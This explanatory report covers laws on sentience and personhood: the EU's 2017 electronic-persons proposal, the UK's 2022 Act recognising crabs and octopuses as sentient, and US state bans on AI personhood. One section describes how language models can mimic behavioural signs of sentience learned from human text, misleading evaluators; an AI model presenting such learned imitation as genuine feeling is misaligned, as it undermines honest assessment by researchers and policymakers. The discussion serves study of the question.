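# Animal sentience and AI sentience in legislation: the European Union, the United Kingdom and the US states

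## Sentience, legal personhood and the European proposal for electronic persons

Legislatures in Europe and the United States have begun to decide by law whether certain animals can feel and whether artificial intelligence (AI) can hold rights. The United Kingdom recognised crabs, lobsters and octopuses as sentient in 2022. Idaho and Utah have barred AI from legal personhood, and lawmakers in other US states have proposed declaring it nonsentient. An earlier dispute arose in the European Union in 2017, when the European Parliament asked the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, to consider whether some robots should become "electronic persons". The proposal was mostly about who pays for accidents, though news outlets reported it as a plan for robot rights.

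### Sentience, moral status and legal personhood

Sentience is the capacity to have feelings. *Review of the evidence of sentience in cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (Birch, Browning and colleagues, 2021) lists pain, pleasure, hunger, thirst, warmth, joy, comfort and excitement as examples. Whether a given animal is sentient is a hard question of fact, and a parliament can get it wrong.

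Moral status is an ethical concept. A being has it if what happens to the being matters for the being's own sake, not only because someone else cares about it or owns it. Many philosophers think sentience is enough for moral status, since suffering is bad for the creature that suffers. They disagree about whether anything else, such as the ability to reason and make plans, would also be enough.

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. The Law Commission (2025), which reviews the law of England and Wales, says it commonly includes the ability to own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in one's own name. A legislature can create a new legal person by passing an act, but legislation cannot change whether something is sentient.

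Lawyers divide legal persons into natural persons, who are human beings, and juridical persons, which are companies and similar bodies. *Legal Personhood*, a Cambridge book, calls the second group artificial persons. Legal persons need not all have the same rights and duties. A company, for example, can own land but cannot marry or vote. In 1949 the International Court of Justice advised that the United Nations was a legal person and could bring claims against states, but that this did not make it a state.

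The law can grant personhood to things that are not sentient and deny it to beings that are. A company can own a factory and be sued for its pollution, though it feels nothing. New Zealand has given legal personality to a river, and India to temples. UK law recognises crabs as sentient but not as legal persons, so they cannot own anything or bring a claim, and any protection they get takes the form of duties on humans. Legal systems have also refused personhood to enslaved people, whose capacity to suffer was never in serious doubt.

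### Paragraph 59(f)

The European proposal began in the Parliament's Legal Affairs Committee, which set up a working group on robotics in January 2015. Mady Delvaux, a socialist from Luxembourg, was the rapporteur, the member who drafts the committee's text and steers it through. The Parliament cannot introduce EU legislation itself, but it can ask the Commission to do so. It made that request on 16 February 2017 in a non-binding resolution, the European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017). The official summary, the European Parliament's *Civil law rules on robotics*, gives the vote as 451 to 138 with 20 abstentions, but the Parliament's press office reported 396 to 123 with 85 abstentions at the time.

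In paragraph 59, members asked the Commission to consider "all possible legal solutions" when it assessed the impact of a future law, and gave six examples. Five deal with compulsory insurance, compensation funds, limited liability for those who pay into a fund, and a public register linking each robot to its fund. The last, point (f), is to create "a specific legal status for robots" at some later stage. Under it, the most advanced autonomous robots, if no others, could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The status might also extend to robots that make autonomous decisions or deal independently with other people.

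The preamble shows that the Parliament was worried that existing rules might leave a person harmed by a robot with nobody to claim from, a problem lawyers call a liability gap. Those rules work when someone can trace the robot's act back to a manufacturer, owner or user who could have foreseen and avoided it. A robot that learns from its own experience may behave in ways that none of them chose or predicted.

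### Who pays for the injury

The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that cleans and does small repairs without supervision. Its makers designed it to recognise people and avoid harming them, followed every standard and tested it heavily. The robot injures an infant while cleaning, and nobody can find out why, though it may have mistaken the child for rubbish.

Under fault liability the parents have to show that somebody was careless. In the English law of negligence even a very small risk can be foreseeable, and the claimant does not have to show that anyone could have predicted exactly how the accident would happen. It is foreseeable that a machine that shares rooms with an infant might hurt the infant, which weakens the defence that the accident was unforeseeable. The main obstacle for the parents is proving breach of duty. If the makers took all reasonable precautions,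 they broke no duty and the family bears the whole loss. The Law Commission adds that this is not automatically a defect in the law, because plenty of ordinary accidents also leave nobody liable.

The EU's 1985 directive on defective products already provided a form of liability without fault, but the injured person had to prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them. Members of the European Parliament doubted that this would work for a robot that had learned its harmful behaviour after leaving the factory.

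Strict liability backed by compulsory insurance goes further. The family has to show only that the robot's harmful functioning caused the injury. The producer or owner is liable however careful they were, and their insurer pays. Premiums spread the cost over everyone who makes or buys robots, much as they do for cars, and a fund pays when a robot is uninsured.

If the robot is an electronic person, the family claims against it and is paid from the robot's own fund. Somebody has to fill that fund, presumably the manufacturer, programmer, owner or user, so the money comes from much the same people as before. The outcome changes when the fund runs out. Suppose the child's care will cost €500,000 and the fund holds €200,000. Adequate insurance would pay the full sum, but if the robot is the only defendant, the family is €300,000 short and cannot sue anyone else for the rest.

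The Parliament did not want that result. Paragraph 52 of the resolution rules out reducing compensation for personal injury merely because a non-human agent caused it. But meeting that requirement takes a solvent company, owner or insurer behind the robot, and once there is one, the robot's personhood seems to add little for the family. It would spare them from working out which of several firms in a long supply chain to sue, but a rule making one named party strictly liable would also do that and would be simpler.

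### The open letter and the liability shield

In *European civil law rules in robotics*, a study for the Legal Affairs Committee, the French legal scholar Nathalie Nevejans (2016) argued that an insurance scheme, perhaps combined with a compensation fund, would compensate victims far more effectively than a new kind of person. The Parliament kept electronic persons on its list anyway. When the Commission began drafting its AI strategy, Nevejans (2018) wrote an open letter against electronic persons and called for signatures. Delcker (2018), in *Europe divided over robot 'personhood'*, counted 156 experts from 14 countries in April. The number had reached 257 by 8 June, according to a signatory's account on the RENFORCE Blog (2018). The signatories included AI and robotics researchers, lawyers, doctors, ethicists and people from industry.

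The signatories rejected each legal model that a robot's status might follow. Under the natural person model, the robot would hold human rights, such as the right to dignity or to pay for its work, and this would conflict with the rights of actual humans. TechSPARK's *Bristol AI experts say rights for robots could be dangerous for humanity* (2018) reported that the company model would require human beings to represent and direct the robot, and that an autonomous robot has none. The remaining model was the trust, in which a trustee manages assets for someone else's benefit. The signatories thought it too complicated, and it would still leave a human being responsible in the last resort.

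The objection from human rights applies more to Delvaux's first draft than to the text the Parliament adopted. Delvaux (2016), *Recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, proposed giving electronic persons "specific rights and obligations". The adopted paragraph mentions only responsibility for damage, and since legal personhood is a set of separable rights and duties, a legislature could impose that duty without adding a right to dignity. The objection from company law is harder to answer. A company acts through its directors and employees, and a court can sometimes hold the people behind it liable. Nevejans argued in 2016 that if there is a human behind the robot, electronic personhood is a roundabout way of reaching that human, and if there isn't, a machine has to take part in legal life by itself.

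The letter's signatories also said that the Parliament overvalued what even the most advanced robots could do and had "a superficial understanding" of unpredictability and self-learning, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. This criticism has held up less well than their legal one. By 2025 the Law Commission was describing AI agents that can take an instruction to book a holiday, break it into steps and carry them out with little or no human input. Greater autonomy makes it more urgent to close the liability gap, but it doesn't make giving a robot its own fund a better way to do so.

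In 2017, before the letter, academic critics had also warned that people who expect to cause harm would have a reason to use an electronic person to shield themselves from liability. The International Tin Council illustrates the risk. Several states created it as a separate legal person and used it to try to corner the world tin market. It ran up debts, the price of tin collapsed, and it could not pay its creditors. The House of Lords, then the highest UK court, found no rule that let the creditors recover their money from the member states. Courts rarely look behind a company to hold its owners liable. A robot that no human directs may have no owner to hold liable, and a robot without money could neither pay compensation nor be imprisoned.

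Delvaux answered the letter on 13 April 2018. She said in a press release, which Agence Europe's *European Parliament does not want to give robots human rights* summarised, that the Parliament had never intended to give robots human rights and had asked the Commission to analyse the consequences and explore the legal questions. Maastricht University's *The timeline of e-personhood* (2019) reports her as saying that the aim was to open a debate about liability and that she had not put personhood forward as the best solution.

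The adopted text largely supports her. Paragraph 56 states that "at least at the present stage the responsibility must lie with a human". Her draft gave critics more to object to. It called for rules on how a machine could itself be held responsible, and it would have lowered the responsibility of other parties as a robot's autonomy grew. In the final version, greater autonomy and longer training increase the responsibility of the robot's trainer.

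### How far sentience figured

Sentience played very little part in the proposal for electronic persons. Delvaux's draft applied Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics to designers and users "until such time, if ever, that robots become or are made self-aware". Another recital raised the question of whether robots should count as natural persons, legal persons, animals or objects. Neither wording is in the resolution that was adopted. Self-awareness also differs from sentience, since a machine might keep track of its own states without feeling anything.

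The adopted resolution describes a robot's autonomy as purely technological and lists the absence of biological life as a characteristic of a smart robot. It discusses only human emotions. Members worried that children, the elderly and people with disabilities might grow attached to machines. The committee's explanatory statement, in the European Parliament's *Report with recommendations to the Commission on Civil Law Rules on Robotics*, puts the legal status of robots under the heading of liability and gives legal certainty for producers and consumers as the reason for clarifying it.

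In 2016, Nevejans wrote that campaigners who want legal personality for animals argue from consciousness and the capacity to suffer, while the draft on robots made no such link and pursued "a simple operational objective". But she also asked how a machine without consciousness, feelings or a will of its own could become a legal actor. Companies are legal persons and have no feelings either, so a lack of feelings cannot be what disqualifies a robot. Her argument needs the premise that humans act for a company.

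### What EU law did instead

Nevejans had feared that the Commission would take up electronic persons in its AI strategy. The strategy came out on 25 April 2018, less than three weeks after the date on her letter, and does not mention them. The letter may not be the reason, since Carlos Moedas, the research commissioner, had already responded to the Parliament's report by pointing to existing EU legislation that applied to robots, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Civil law rules on robotics*.

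The Parliament itself then dropped the idea. In an October 2020 resolution on civil liability for AI, it said there was no need to give AI systems legal personality, because the harm they do nearly always comes from someone building, deploying or interfering with them. It asked for strict liability and compulsory insurance for the operators of high-risk systems, which is close to the first option on the 2017 list.

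In 2022 the Commission proposed a milder measure, an AI Liability Directive that would have kept fault as the basis of these claims but made fault and causation easier to prove. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The companion measure, a revised Product Liability Directive, did become law. It covers software, including AI systems, and applies from 9 December 2026, though products already on the market by then stay under the 1985 rules.

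The new directive would probably help the infant's family considerably. A court can presume a defect when a product obviously malfunctions in ordinary use, and it must consider the product's ability to keep learning after sale. The maker can still try to show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, unless national law excludes that defence. The gap is therefore narrower than in 2017 but not closed, and the defendant is always a company or a human being.

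### The Law Commission's discussion paper

In July 2025 the Law Commission took up the question for England and Wales in a paper that contains no proposals for law reform. *Artificial Intelligence and the Law* ends by discussing what it calls the "perhaps radical" option of giving some AI systems legal personality. The possible benefits it mentions are filling liability gaps, encouraging innovation by separating developers from liability, and even giving the systems themselves a reason to behave safely. It also mentions the risk of liability shields and the difficulty of having an AI system hold money that a claimant could reach.

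These are the same considerations as in 2017. The paper does not list whether an AI system could suffer as a reason for or against personality. The closest it comes is to mention awareness, along with autonomy and intentionality, as a feature that theorists have proposed as a threshold for personality. The Law Commission finds it unclear that any current system is advanced enough to qualify, but expects the option to attract more attention as the technology improves. It also warns that personality would leave much unsettled, such as what counts as reasonable care from a system that outperforms human professionals at some tasks and does worse at others. If English law on robot accidents changes soon, the change is more likely to come from the Law Commission's pending project on product liability, which will consider AI.

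## How the United Kingdom came to recognise crabs and octopuses as sentient

As a member of the EU, the United Kingdom was subject to Article 13 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. The article requires the EU and its member states to "pay full regard to the welfare requirements of animals" when they make policy on agriculture, fisheries, transport, research and a few other subjects, "since animals are sentient beings". They must also respect customs relating to religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. The treaty does not define a sentient being or list the animals that qualify.

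Brexit ended that duty. Members of Parliament tried to write Article 13 into the law that took the UK out of the EU, but the government refused, saying it would look for another way to recognise sentience. The *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 Explanatory Notes* (2022), by the Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra), describe what followed. Defra published a draft bill on both sentience and sentencing in December 2017, and a select committee advised it to legislate on sentience separately. The Conservatives promised new laws on animal sentience in their 2019 manifesto. On 13 May 2021 they introduced a bill in the House of Lords, which at that point covered only vertebrates.

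Defra had meanwhile commissioned a review of the evidence on sentience in two groups of invertebrates, decapods (which include crabs, lobsters, crayfish, prawns and shrimps) and cephalopods (octopuses, squid, cuttlefish and nautiluses). Jonathan Birch, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, wrote it with Charlotte Burn, Alexandra Schnell, Heather Browning and Andrew Crump. Two outside experts chosen by Defra reviewed it before it came out on 19 November 2021. The Lords added both groups to the bill on 6 December.

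### Eight criteria

Nobody can directly observe another being's feelings. Humans can report theirs, and other mammals also have a neocortex, the part of the human brain most closely linked to conscious experience. The comparison with humans is weaker for fish and fails for invertebrates, which have been evolving separately from humans for more than 500 million years. Birch and colleagues argued that an unfamiliar brain does not rule out sentience. Similarly, an octopus can see even though its eye has a very different structure from a mammal's.

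Birch and colleagues therefore looked at behaviour as well as anatomy, and tried to exclude mere reflexes, because an animal can detect damage (nociception) without feeling anything. In experiments, severed octopus arms still pulled away from pinches and acid, and people pull a hand off a hot stove before they feel pain. Under an influential list of criteria from 1991, designed with vertebrates in mind, any response "functionally similar to the human response" counted, which could include a reflex. The team used a new list of eight criteria to assess more than 300 scientific studies.

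For each group of animals, they recorded how confident they were that it met each criterion. "Very high" meant the evidence left no room for reasonable doubt, and "high" meant they were convinced but some doubt remained. "Medium" meant they had concerns about how reliable the evidence was. "Low" and "very low" meant there was little good evidence either way, not that the animal probably failed the criterion. The table gives their ratings for octopuses, true crabs and penaeid shrimps, the family that includes the farmed king prawn.

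| Criterion | Octopuses | True crabs | Penaeid shrimps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Receptors that detect harmful stimuli | Very high | High | High |
| 2. Brain regions that combine information from different senses | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 3. Nerve pathways from the receptors to those regions | High | Low | Low |
| 4. Painkillers, anaesthetics or the body's own chemicals change the response to harm | High | Very high | Medium |
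| 5. The animal trades off a threat against a reward | Medium | Low | Low |
| 6. It protects an injury flexibly, for example by tending or guarding the wound | Very high | Very high | Low |
| 7. It learns to link harm with other things, or learns new ways to avoid it | Very high | High | Low |
| 8. When injured, it values painkillers or anaesthetics, for example by seeking them out | High | Very low | Very low |
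| Criteria met with high or very high confidence | 7 | 5 | 1 |

Evidence of sentience counts as very strong if an animal meets seven or eight criteria with at least high confidence, strong if it meets five or six, substantial if it meets three or four, and some evidence if it meets two. If it meets one or none, sentience is "unknown or unlikely", depending on whether scientists have hardly looked or have looked and found nothing. The evidence is therefore very strong for octopuses and strong for true crabs. Penaeid shrimps meet only the first criterion, which is also the weakest, since an animal could have the receptors and feel nothing.

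To check the criteria, Birch and colleagues considered animals at either end of the scale. Laboratory rats would meet all eight criteria, while jellyfish and sea anemones would not convincingly meet any. The number of criteria an animal meets is still a rough measure of the evidence for its sentience. In her foreword to the review, the Cambridge psychologist Nicola Clayton wondered whether some criteria tend to go together, such as the fourth and eighth, which both concern painkillers. If they do, meeting both provides less than two independent pieces of evidence. Birch and colleagues called their grading scheme a rule of thumb and decided against numerical weights, which they thought would be somewhat arbitrary.

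### Why the recommendation covered every species

Despite these differences, Birch and colleagues recommended that UK animal welfare law treat all cephalopods and all decapods as sentient. There are about 750 species of cephalopod and 15,000 of decapod, and researchers have tested very few of them.

Their main reason was that the ratings partly reflect how much scientists have studied each animal. Scientists have studied octopuses and true crabs extensively, but have done little research on penaeid shrimps and nautiluses. The reviewers lacked confidence that a group met a criterion only because positive evidence was missing, and they never had high confidence that a group failed one. Much of the evidence on mammals comes from laboratory rats, but Parliament has never required tests on other mammals before protecting them. A law that protected true crabs but not lobsters or hermit crabs would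 also confuse people who do not know how zoologists classify crustaceans.

The comparison with mammals is persuasive for lobsters and less so for penaeid shrimps. The evidence on penaeids is thin because little research has been done, so the case for including them has to rest on evidence from their relatives. But penaeids belong to a different suborder from every other decapod that Birch and colleagues rated. Birch and colleagues acknowledged that including them was a precaution, and argued that it is sometimes necessary to act without certainty where the risk to welfare is severe. The UK had set a precedent in 1993 by bringing the common octopus under its law on animal experiments, although its advisers said the evidence was too weak for any certainty.

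Members of the same team acknowledged in *Animal welfare risks from commercial practices involving cephalopod molluscs and decapod crustaceans* (2025) that researchers still disagree about how to interpret the evidence and whether to consider these animals sentient.

The team has since reassessed the cephalopods in *Sentience in cephalopod molluscs* (Schnell, Browning and colleagues, 2026). They tightened the seventh criterion to exclude the simplest kinds of learning, because humans seem able to learn in those ways unconsciously. Octopuses and cuttlefish now meet six criteria with at least high confidence, squid five and nautiluses one. In 2021, octopuses met seven, cuttlefish and squid four each, and nautiluses one. A manuscript version of the new article had seven for octopuses and four each for cuttlefish and squid, so the totals depend a good deal on expert judgement. The case for treating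 octopuses, cuttlefish and squid alike is stronger than it was, and nautiluses are still covered mainly because of their relatives.

### What the Act requires

The UK Parliament's *Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022* became law on 28 April 2022. Most of the six-section Act concerns an Animal Sentience Committee, which the Secretary of State must maintain and whose members the Secretary of State appoints. The committee may examine any UK government policy at any stage, except on matters that belong to the devolved legislatures in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. It reports on whether ministers are having, or have had, "all due regard" to the ways the policy might harm "the welfare of animals as sentient beings", and it can recommend what they should do next.

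The Secretary of State must lay a response before Parliament within three months, not counting long parliamentary breaks. The committee's recommendations must respect laws and customs on religious rites, cultural traditions and regional heritage. This requirement takes its wording almost directly from Article 13. If the committee reviewed the rules on religious slaughter, for instance, it could publish its view on whether ministers had considered the animals' suffering, but its recommendations would have to respect the practice.

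Section 5 of the Act defines an animal as any vertebrate other than a human, any cephalopod and any decapod. Parliament recognised octopuses and crabs as sentient by including cephalopods and decapods in this definition. The Act does not define sentience. It creates no offence, so nobody can be prosecuted under it for hurting a lobster, and it gives lobsters no rights or legal personhood.

In the Lords, several Conservative peers objected that the bill did not define its central term and that the committee's reports would give campaigners material for challenging ministers in court. The government answered that a fixed definition was unnecessary because the science would keep changing, and that ministers would still make the decisions. Defra makes the second point in its notes, explaining that the welfare of sentient animals need not take precedence over other considerations. The missing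 definition matters less than the peers suggested, because the committee can look up whether an animal is on the list. The term "all due regard" is vaguer. In *Some Thoughts on the Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022*, the legal scholar Joshua Jowitt (2022) pointed out that a bold committee could ask whether ministers had chosen the least harmful policy available, while a timid one could ask only whether they had thought about animals before going ahead.

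Jowitt hoped that the Act would make animals' interests part of policymaking. David Illingworth, in reply, doubted it. He thought that a minister who rejected the committee's advice and gave reasons would be hard to challenge in court, since a claimant would have to show that the decision was irrational. Illingworth seems to be right, given the Act's text. Article 13 requires governments themselves to consider animals, whereas the Act lets a committee ask whether ministers have done so and requires ministers only to reply. However, the committee can look at any area of central government policy, while Article 13 applies only to listed areas.

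Ministers can extend the Act to more animals by regulations, if both Houses of Parliament approve. The power covers only invertebrates, which the Act defines by reference to the Animal Welfare Act 2006 as any animals that are not vertebrates. If a minister became convinced that an AI system could suffer, Parliament would have to pass a new Act to cover it.

### What recognition has changed

The committee began work in May 2023. By April 2026 its official page listed ten reports, on subjects including glue traps, dangerous dogs, renting with pets and online safety. None was specifically about crabs or octopuses.

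In March 2026, for example, the Animal Sentience Committee (2026) reported on the government's June 2025 decision to restrict lead shot and large-calibre lead bullets, which poison birds and other wildlife. The committee welcomed the policy and found that ministers had shown due regard "in almost all areas". It was concerned that steel shot can be less lethal than lead, so hunters who did not change how they shoot might wound more animals instead of killing them. It recommended independent guidance for shooters, monitoring of ammunition sales, and consideration of licences for airguns, which the restriction does not cover.

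The new rules came into force on 1 April, and the government replied on 31 July. The *Government response to the Animal Sentience Committee report* (2026) "notes" most of the committee's points. The government said that it would monitor the guidance that shooting organisations produce, that good practice can avoid any loss of lethality, and that licensing airguns is a matter for the Home Office. It made no commitment to track sales. The committee obtained the public explanation that the Act provides for, but only after the rules had taken effect.

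Recognition has done less for the animals the Lords added in 2021, because most laws that protect animals have their own definitions of "animal". In January 2026 the committee compared ten of these laws in a letter, *Welfare implications of legislative differences in the definition of 'animals'*. The Animal Welfare Act 2006, which makes it a crime to cause unnecessary suffering, covers neither crabs nor octopuses. The law on animal experiments covers octopuses but not crabs, so a scientist needs a licence for a painful procedure on an octopus but can do the same to a crab without a licence or an ethical review. The committee said these differences could not be justified scientifically and asked for the 2022 list to apply across all these laws.

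The letter somewhat overstates the science when it says the 2021 review found "strong scientific evidence" for decapods and cephalopods generally. Birch and colleagues used "strong" for true crabs and weaker terms for most of the rest. The inconsistency does exist, though, and ministers could remove the largest part of it without a new Act. The 2006 Act lets them add invertebrates by regulations if scientific evidence satisfies them that the animals can experience pain or suffering. Birch and colleagues advised in 2021 that both groups met this condition.

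The Home Office has chosen to go slowly on experiments. In a March 2026 letter to its advisers, *Regulation of decapods* (2026), Will Reynolds, its strategic lead for science regulation, said that the government would begin with industry-led welfare standards and voluntary reporting. It would consider legal protection in a later phase, which he said would allow time to build evidence and expertise. A minister repeated the phased approach in June. Birch and colleagues had expected legal protection to cause little disruption, partly because some institutions already require ethical approval for research on crustaceans.

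The law might change soonest on live boiling. The review cites measurements of intense nerve activity lasting up to two and a half minutes after animals went into boiling water. Splitting a lobster lengthwise or spiking a crab takes perhaps 10 to 15 seconds, though it requires skill. In its animal welfare strategy for England, published in December 2025, the government promised guidance on lawful ways to kill decapods, "including by clarifying that live boiling is not an acceptable killing method", as Fish Farmer's *England announces intention to improve farmed fish welfare* reported.

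The word "clarifying" implies that the practice is already illegal. Regulations from 2015 on killing animals also apply to invertebrates, and forbid causing them "any avoidable pain, distress or suffering". The Shellfish Association of Great Britain, an industry body, accepted in its *Crustacean welfare statement* (2026) that these regulations appear to cover decapods, but complained that the government had never explained what they mean in practice. According to Parallel Parliament's *Shellfish* (2026), the minister Angela Eagle told Parliament in March 2026 that the guidance would come, and that research on how live decapods travel "from sea to plate" was due to finish later that year.

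UK Human Rights Blog's *Decapod Crustaceans under the Law* (2026) describes a letter in which campaigners argue that boiling a lobster alive is already unlawful, because quicker methods exist and so the suffering is avoidable. This is a good argument, and the 2022 Act could indirectly strengthen it. The ban on avoidable suffering is older than the Act, but it protects lobsters only if they can suffer, and the Act would make that much harder for a defendant to deny.

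A group of 126 academics and professionals wrote to Defra's ministers on 26 November 2026. The philosopher Walter Veit, who signed the letter, published it in *Breaking News* (2026). The signatories supported the committee's call for consistent definitions and asked for a clear process for deciding when new evidence should trigger a formal review of an animal's status. Insects are the pressing case, because companies farm them for food and animal feed and there is growing evidence that some of them are sentient. Ministers can add insects to the list, but they are not obliged to look at the evidence. The review of crabs and octopuses happened because Defra chose to commission it.

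### Why the criteria do not work for language models

Birch and colleagues meant their framework to be general enough for other animals, and researchers have since applied it to insects. It is harder to apply to AI, because the first three criteria concern receptors, brain regions and nerves, which a computer program does not have. Failing these criteria would be little evidence that a program lacks feelings, since Birch and colleagues think different structures might produce the same feelings. The remaining criteria are mainly behavioural, and Birch argued in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024) that behavioural criteria are unreliable for large language models, the systems behind chatbots.

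A language model learns from human writing, in which people describe their pain, say what they would give up to avoid it and ask for relief. Suppose a researcher offers a model points in a game and warns that the highest score comes with severe pain. If the model settles for fewer points, it has apparently made the trade-off in the fifth criterion. But people in its training text make that choice all the time, and a system that had only learned to continue such text would make it too. Birch calls this the gaming problem. It can arise whenever training rewards a model for reproducing what humans say, even if there is no intention to deceive.

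A crab that guards a wound is not imitating humans, though its behaviour may have another explanation that involves no feeling. Birch does not rule out sentience in language models, but he thinks researchers should look beneath their behaviour for the kinds of computation that theories of consciousness associate with feeling. Those theories disagree about which computations matter, so a government cannot yet commission an equivalent of the 2021 table for language models.

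## US state laws that deny legal personhood to AI

Four US states have laws that exclude AI from legal personhood. Idaho passed the first in 2022, followed by North Dakota in 2023, Utah in 2024 and Tennessee in 2026. Idaho and Utah forbid the state to grant AI personhood, while North Dakota and Tennessee only changed the definition of "person" in their statutes. All the laws except Tennessee's also exclude animals and the natural environment, and their supporters worried much more about personhood for these than for AI.

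### Idaho and North Dakota

East Idaho News' *Bill would bar Idaho's lands and animals from 'personhood'* reported that Tammy Nichols, a Republican in the Idaho House, wanted to stop campaigners from trying to protect animals and land by winning them some of the rights of a person. Her first bill, in February 2022, denied personhood to "animals" and "inanimate objects". Read literally, it would have denied personhood to humans, who are animals, and arguably to companies, as inanimate objects. She introduced a corrected version, House Bill 720, within a week.

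That version is now Idaho Code's *Personhood Status* (2023), under which "environmental elements, artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, and inanimate objects shall not be granted personhood". A second sentence protects companies, municipalities and other bodies that Idaho law recognised before July 2022. According to the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill 720* (2022), the House passed the bill 50 to 17 and the Senate passed it 30 to 5. The governor signed it on 31 March 2022.

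Liebman (2026) reviewed recordings of the hearings for *Legislating Nonpersonhood*. Nichols told her colleagues that nobody in Idaho was trying to win personhood for nonhumans, and called the bill "proactive". The farming industry had raised the matter with her because it feared rights for farm animals. When a colleague asked for examples of harm elsewhere, she mentioned an orangutan that had moved to Florida after another country recognised it as a person. She also mentioned a planned brothel in Texas whose robots were supposedly going to get workers' rights, which was the closest she came to explaining why the bill covered AI.

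Liebman, who runs an animal justice programme at the University of San Francisco, opposes these laws. He accuses the sponsors in Idaho and Utah of misdescribing existing law and making up scenarios, and some of his quotations support this. Lee Heider, who presented the bill in the Idaho Senate, said that without it a man who kicked a cat could be arrested for kicking a human. But legal personhood would not make a cat human, just as it does not make a company human.

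Senator Michelle Stennett asked Nichols why companies should be persons if nothing else nonhuman could be. Nichols replied only that the bill did not affect companies. The question matters for AI because software can run a company. Liebman cites a 2024 article in which Linda Halsey argued that Idaho should repeal the AI part of the ban because it conflicts with the personhood of companies operated through AI. Idaho's ban prevents an AI system from owning a bank account, but a company can still own one and let the system decide how to spend the money.

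An early draft of the North Dakota Legislative Assembly's *House Bill No. 1361* included corporations and governmental entities among the things that could not become persons, except for those the state already recognised. Read literally, the draft would have left any company founded afterwards unable to sign a contract.

Legislators replaced the ban with a definition. The final text from the North Dakota Legislative Assembly defines a "person" as an individual, an organisation or a government body, and expressly excludes AI, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". LegiScan's *ND HB1361* (2023) lists twelve sponsors, all Republicans, and a final House vote of 85 to 5. The North Dakota Legislative Council's *2023 North Dakota Century Code Title Summaries* (2023) gives the bill's effective date as 12 April 2023. Supporters again focused on nature. NDCAN's *House Bill 1361*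 warned of a worldwide push to make bodies of water legal persons to limit access to natural resources.

A definition is weaker than a ban. When a North Dakota statute allows "a person" to do something, "person" does not include an AI system. But the definition does not stop the legislature from giving an AI system a particular right in a later act, or a court from recognising one in judge-made law.

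### Utah's eleven items

Utah's House Bill 249 is the most thorough of the four laws. It created a chapter of the Utah Code, also headed *Legal Personhood*, under which "a governmental entity may not grant legal personhood to, nor recognize legal personhood in" eleven things:

1. AI
2. inanimate objects
3. bodies of water, whether natural or man-made
4. land
5. buildings and other structures fixed to land
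6. gases in the atmosphere
7. astronomical objects, such as the moon
8. weather
9. plants
10. animals other than humans
11. all remaining forms of nonhuman life, such as bacteria and fungi

The chapter does not mention sentience. It denies legal personhood to AI systems, chimpanzees and clouds alike, and proof that one of them could suffer would not change that.

"Governmental entity" covers courts, the Legislature, local councils, and state or local agencies that make rules or decide cases. A council cannot pass an ordinance that makes a river a legal person. A judge cannot declare it one either, even if the judge thinks that the common law, the body of law that courts develop case by case, has come to support it. The Legislature, however, can lift the ban at any time by repealing the chapter.

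The word "recognize" makes Utah's ban broader than Idaho's, which prohibits only granting personhood. If another state made an AI system a legal person and the system tried to sue in Utah or Idaho, Idaho's text would leave some room to argue that its courts were accepting an existing status rather than granting one. Utah's text bars its courts from accepting that status, at least as far as state law can.

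Companies remain legal persons in Utah even though the chapter has no clause to protect them. It defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of either an individual or "a person other than an individual", which implies that nonhuman persons exist. Liebman points out that Utah's general definition of a person includes corporations. A company is also hard to count as an inanimate object because it is not a physical thing. The bill's sponsor, Republican Walt Brooks, incorrectly told senators that the bill identified personhood as a human being, "and that's it", and Senator Michael Kennedy also wrongly denied that companies are persons at all.

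### The Great Salt Lake

The Great Salt Lake is shrinking because people divert the water that feeds it, and dust from the exposed bed carries arsenic into nearby towns. Campaigners wanted to give the lake legal rights that guardians could enforce in court. They are part of the wider rights-of-nature movement, which has won some local ordinances in the United States and personhood for rivers abroad.

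Opponents of the bill focused mainly on the Great Salt Lake. Nan Seymour of Save Our Great Salt Lake told a House committee that the bill blocked a proven way to restore the lake. In *Utah Advances Anti-Rights of Nature Bill with Implications for Artificial Intelligence*, Debele cites a 2023 Utah State University poll in which about 60 per cent of respondents supported giving the lake its own right to water. The question was about water rights, not personhood, so the result does not show that most Utahns supported legal personhood for the lake.

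Brooks denied that the lake was his reason for the bill. He said that a constituent had suggested the idea and that he had laughed at it, until he searched online and found environmentalists using personhood as a "weapon". KSL's *Utah passes new bill to define personhood amid environmentalist pushback* reports two of his examples, a river in Brazil that had gained rights and a failed attempt to free an elephant from a New York zoo. The campaign for the lake may not have prompted the bill, but the movement behind that campaign did, and the ban would affect the lake first in Utah.

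Norm Thurston, another Republican, made the better argument for the bill. He said that Utah already had ways to protect animals, and that personhood would raise awkward questions such as who would act as an animal's guardian. His point fits the British approach, which protects crabs by imposing duties on humans. It is less convincing for the lake, which was drying up under the existing rules. Kennedy suggested that the Legislature could give the lake a right to function without making it a person. It is unclear whether the new chapter allows this. It does if "the legal rights and obligations" of a person means the whole set, but not if it means any one of them.

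Liebman reports no argument about AI from either side at the Utah hearings. Debele noted at the time that the ban responded to an actual movement for the rights of nature, while the AI part was speculative. The House passed the bill by 58 votes to 11 on 30 January 2024 and the Senate by 19 to 6 on 15 February. The governor signed it on 20 March (FastDemocracy, *H.B. 249 Utah Legal Personhood Amendments*, 2024), and it took effect on 1 May. By Liebman's count, Democrats in Idaho and Utah voted 34 to 3 against the two bans, and only five Republicans voted against them.

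### The lawsuit against Utah's ban

The Nonhuman Rights Project, which brought the New York elephant case, sued Utah on 29 January 2025. In its complaint (Nonhuman Rights Project, 2025), the group accepted that a legislature may create and change law, but objected that with this statute the legislature had told judges what to conclude before they had heard a case. It argued that judges decide who holds rights under the common law, so the ban violated the separation of powers in Utah's constitution. Davis (2025), in *NhRP argues Utah court must allow H.B. 249 lawsuit to proceed*, stressed that the group was not asking the court to decide whether animals have rights. Because the group challenged the whole statute, a win would also have removed the ban on AI personhood.

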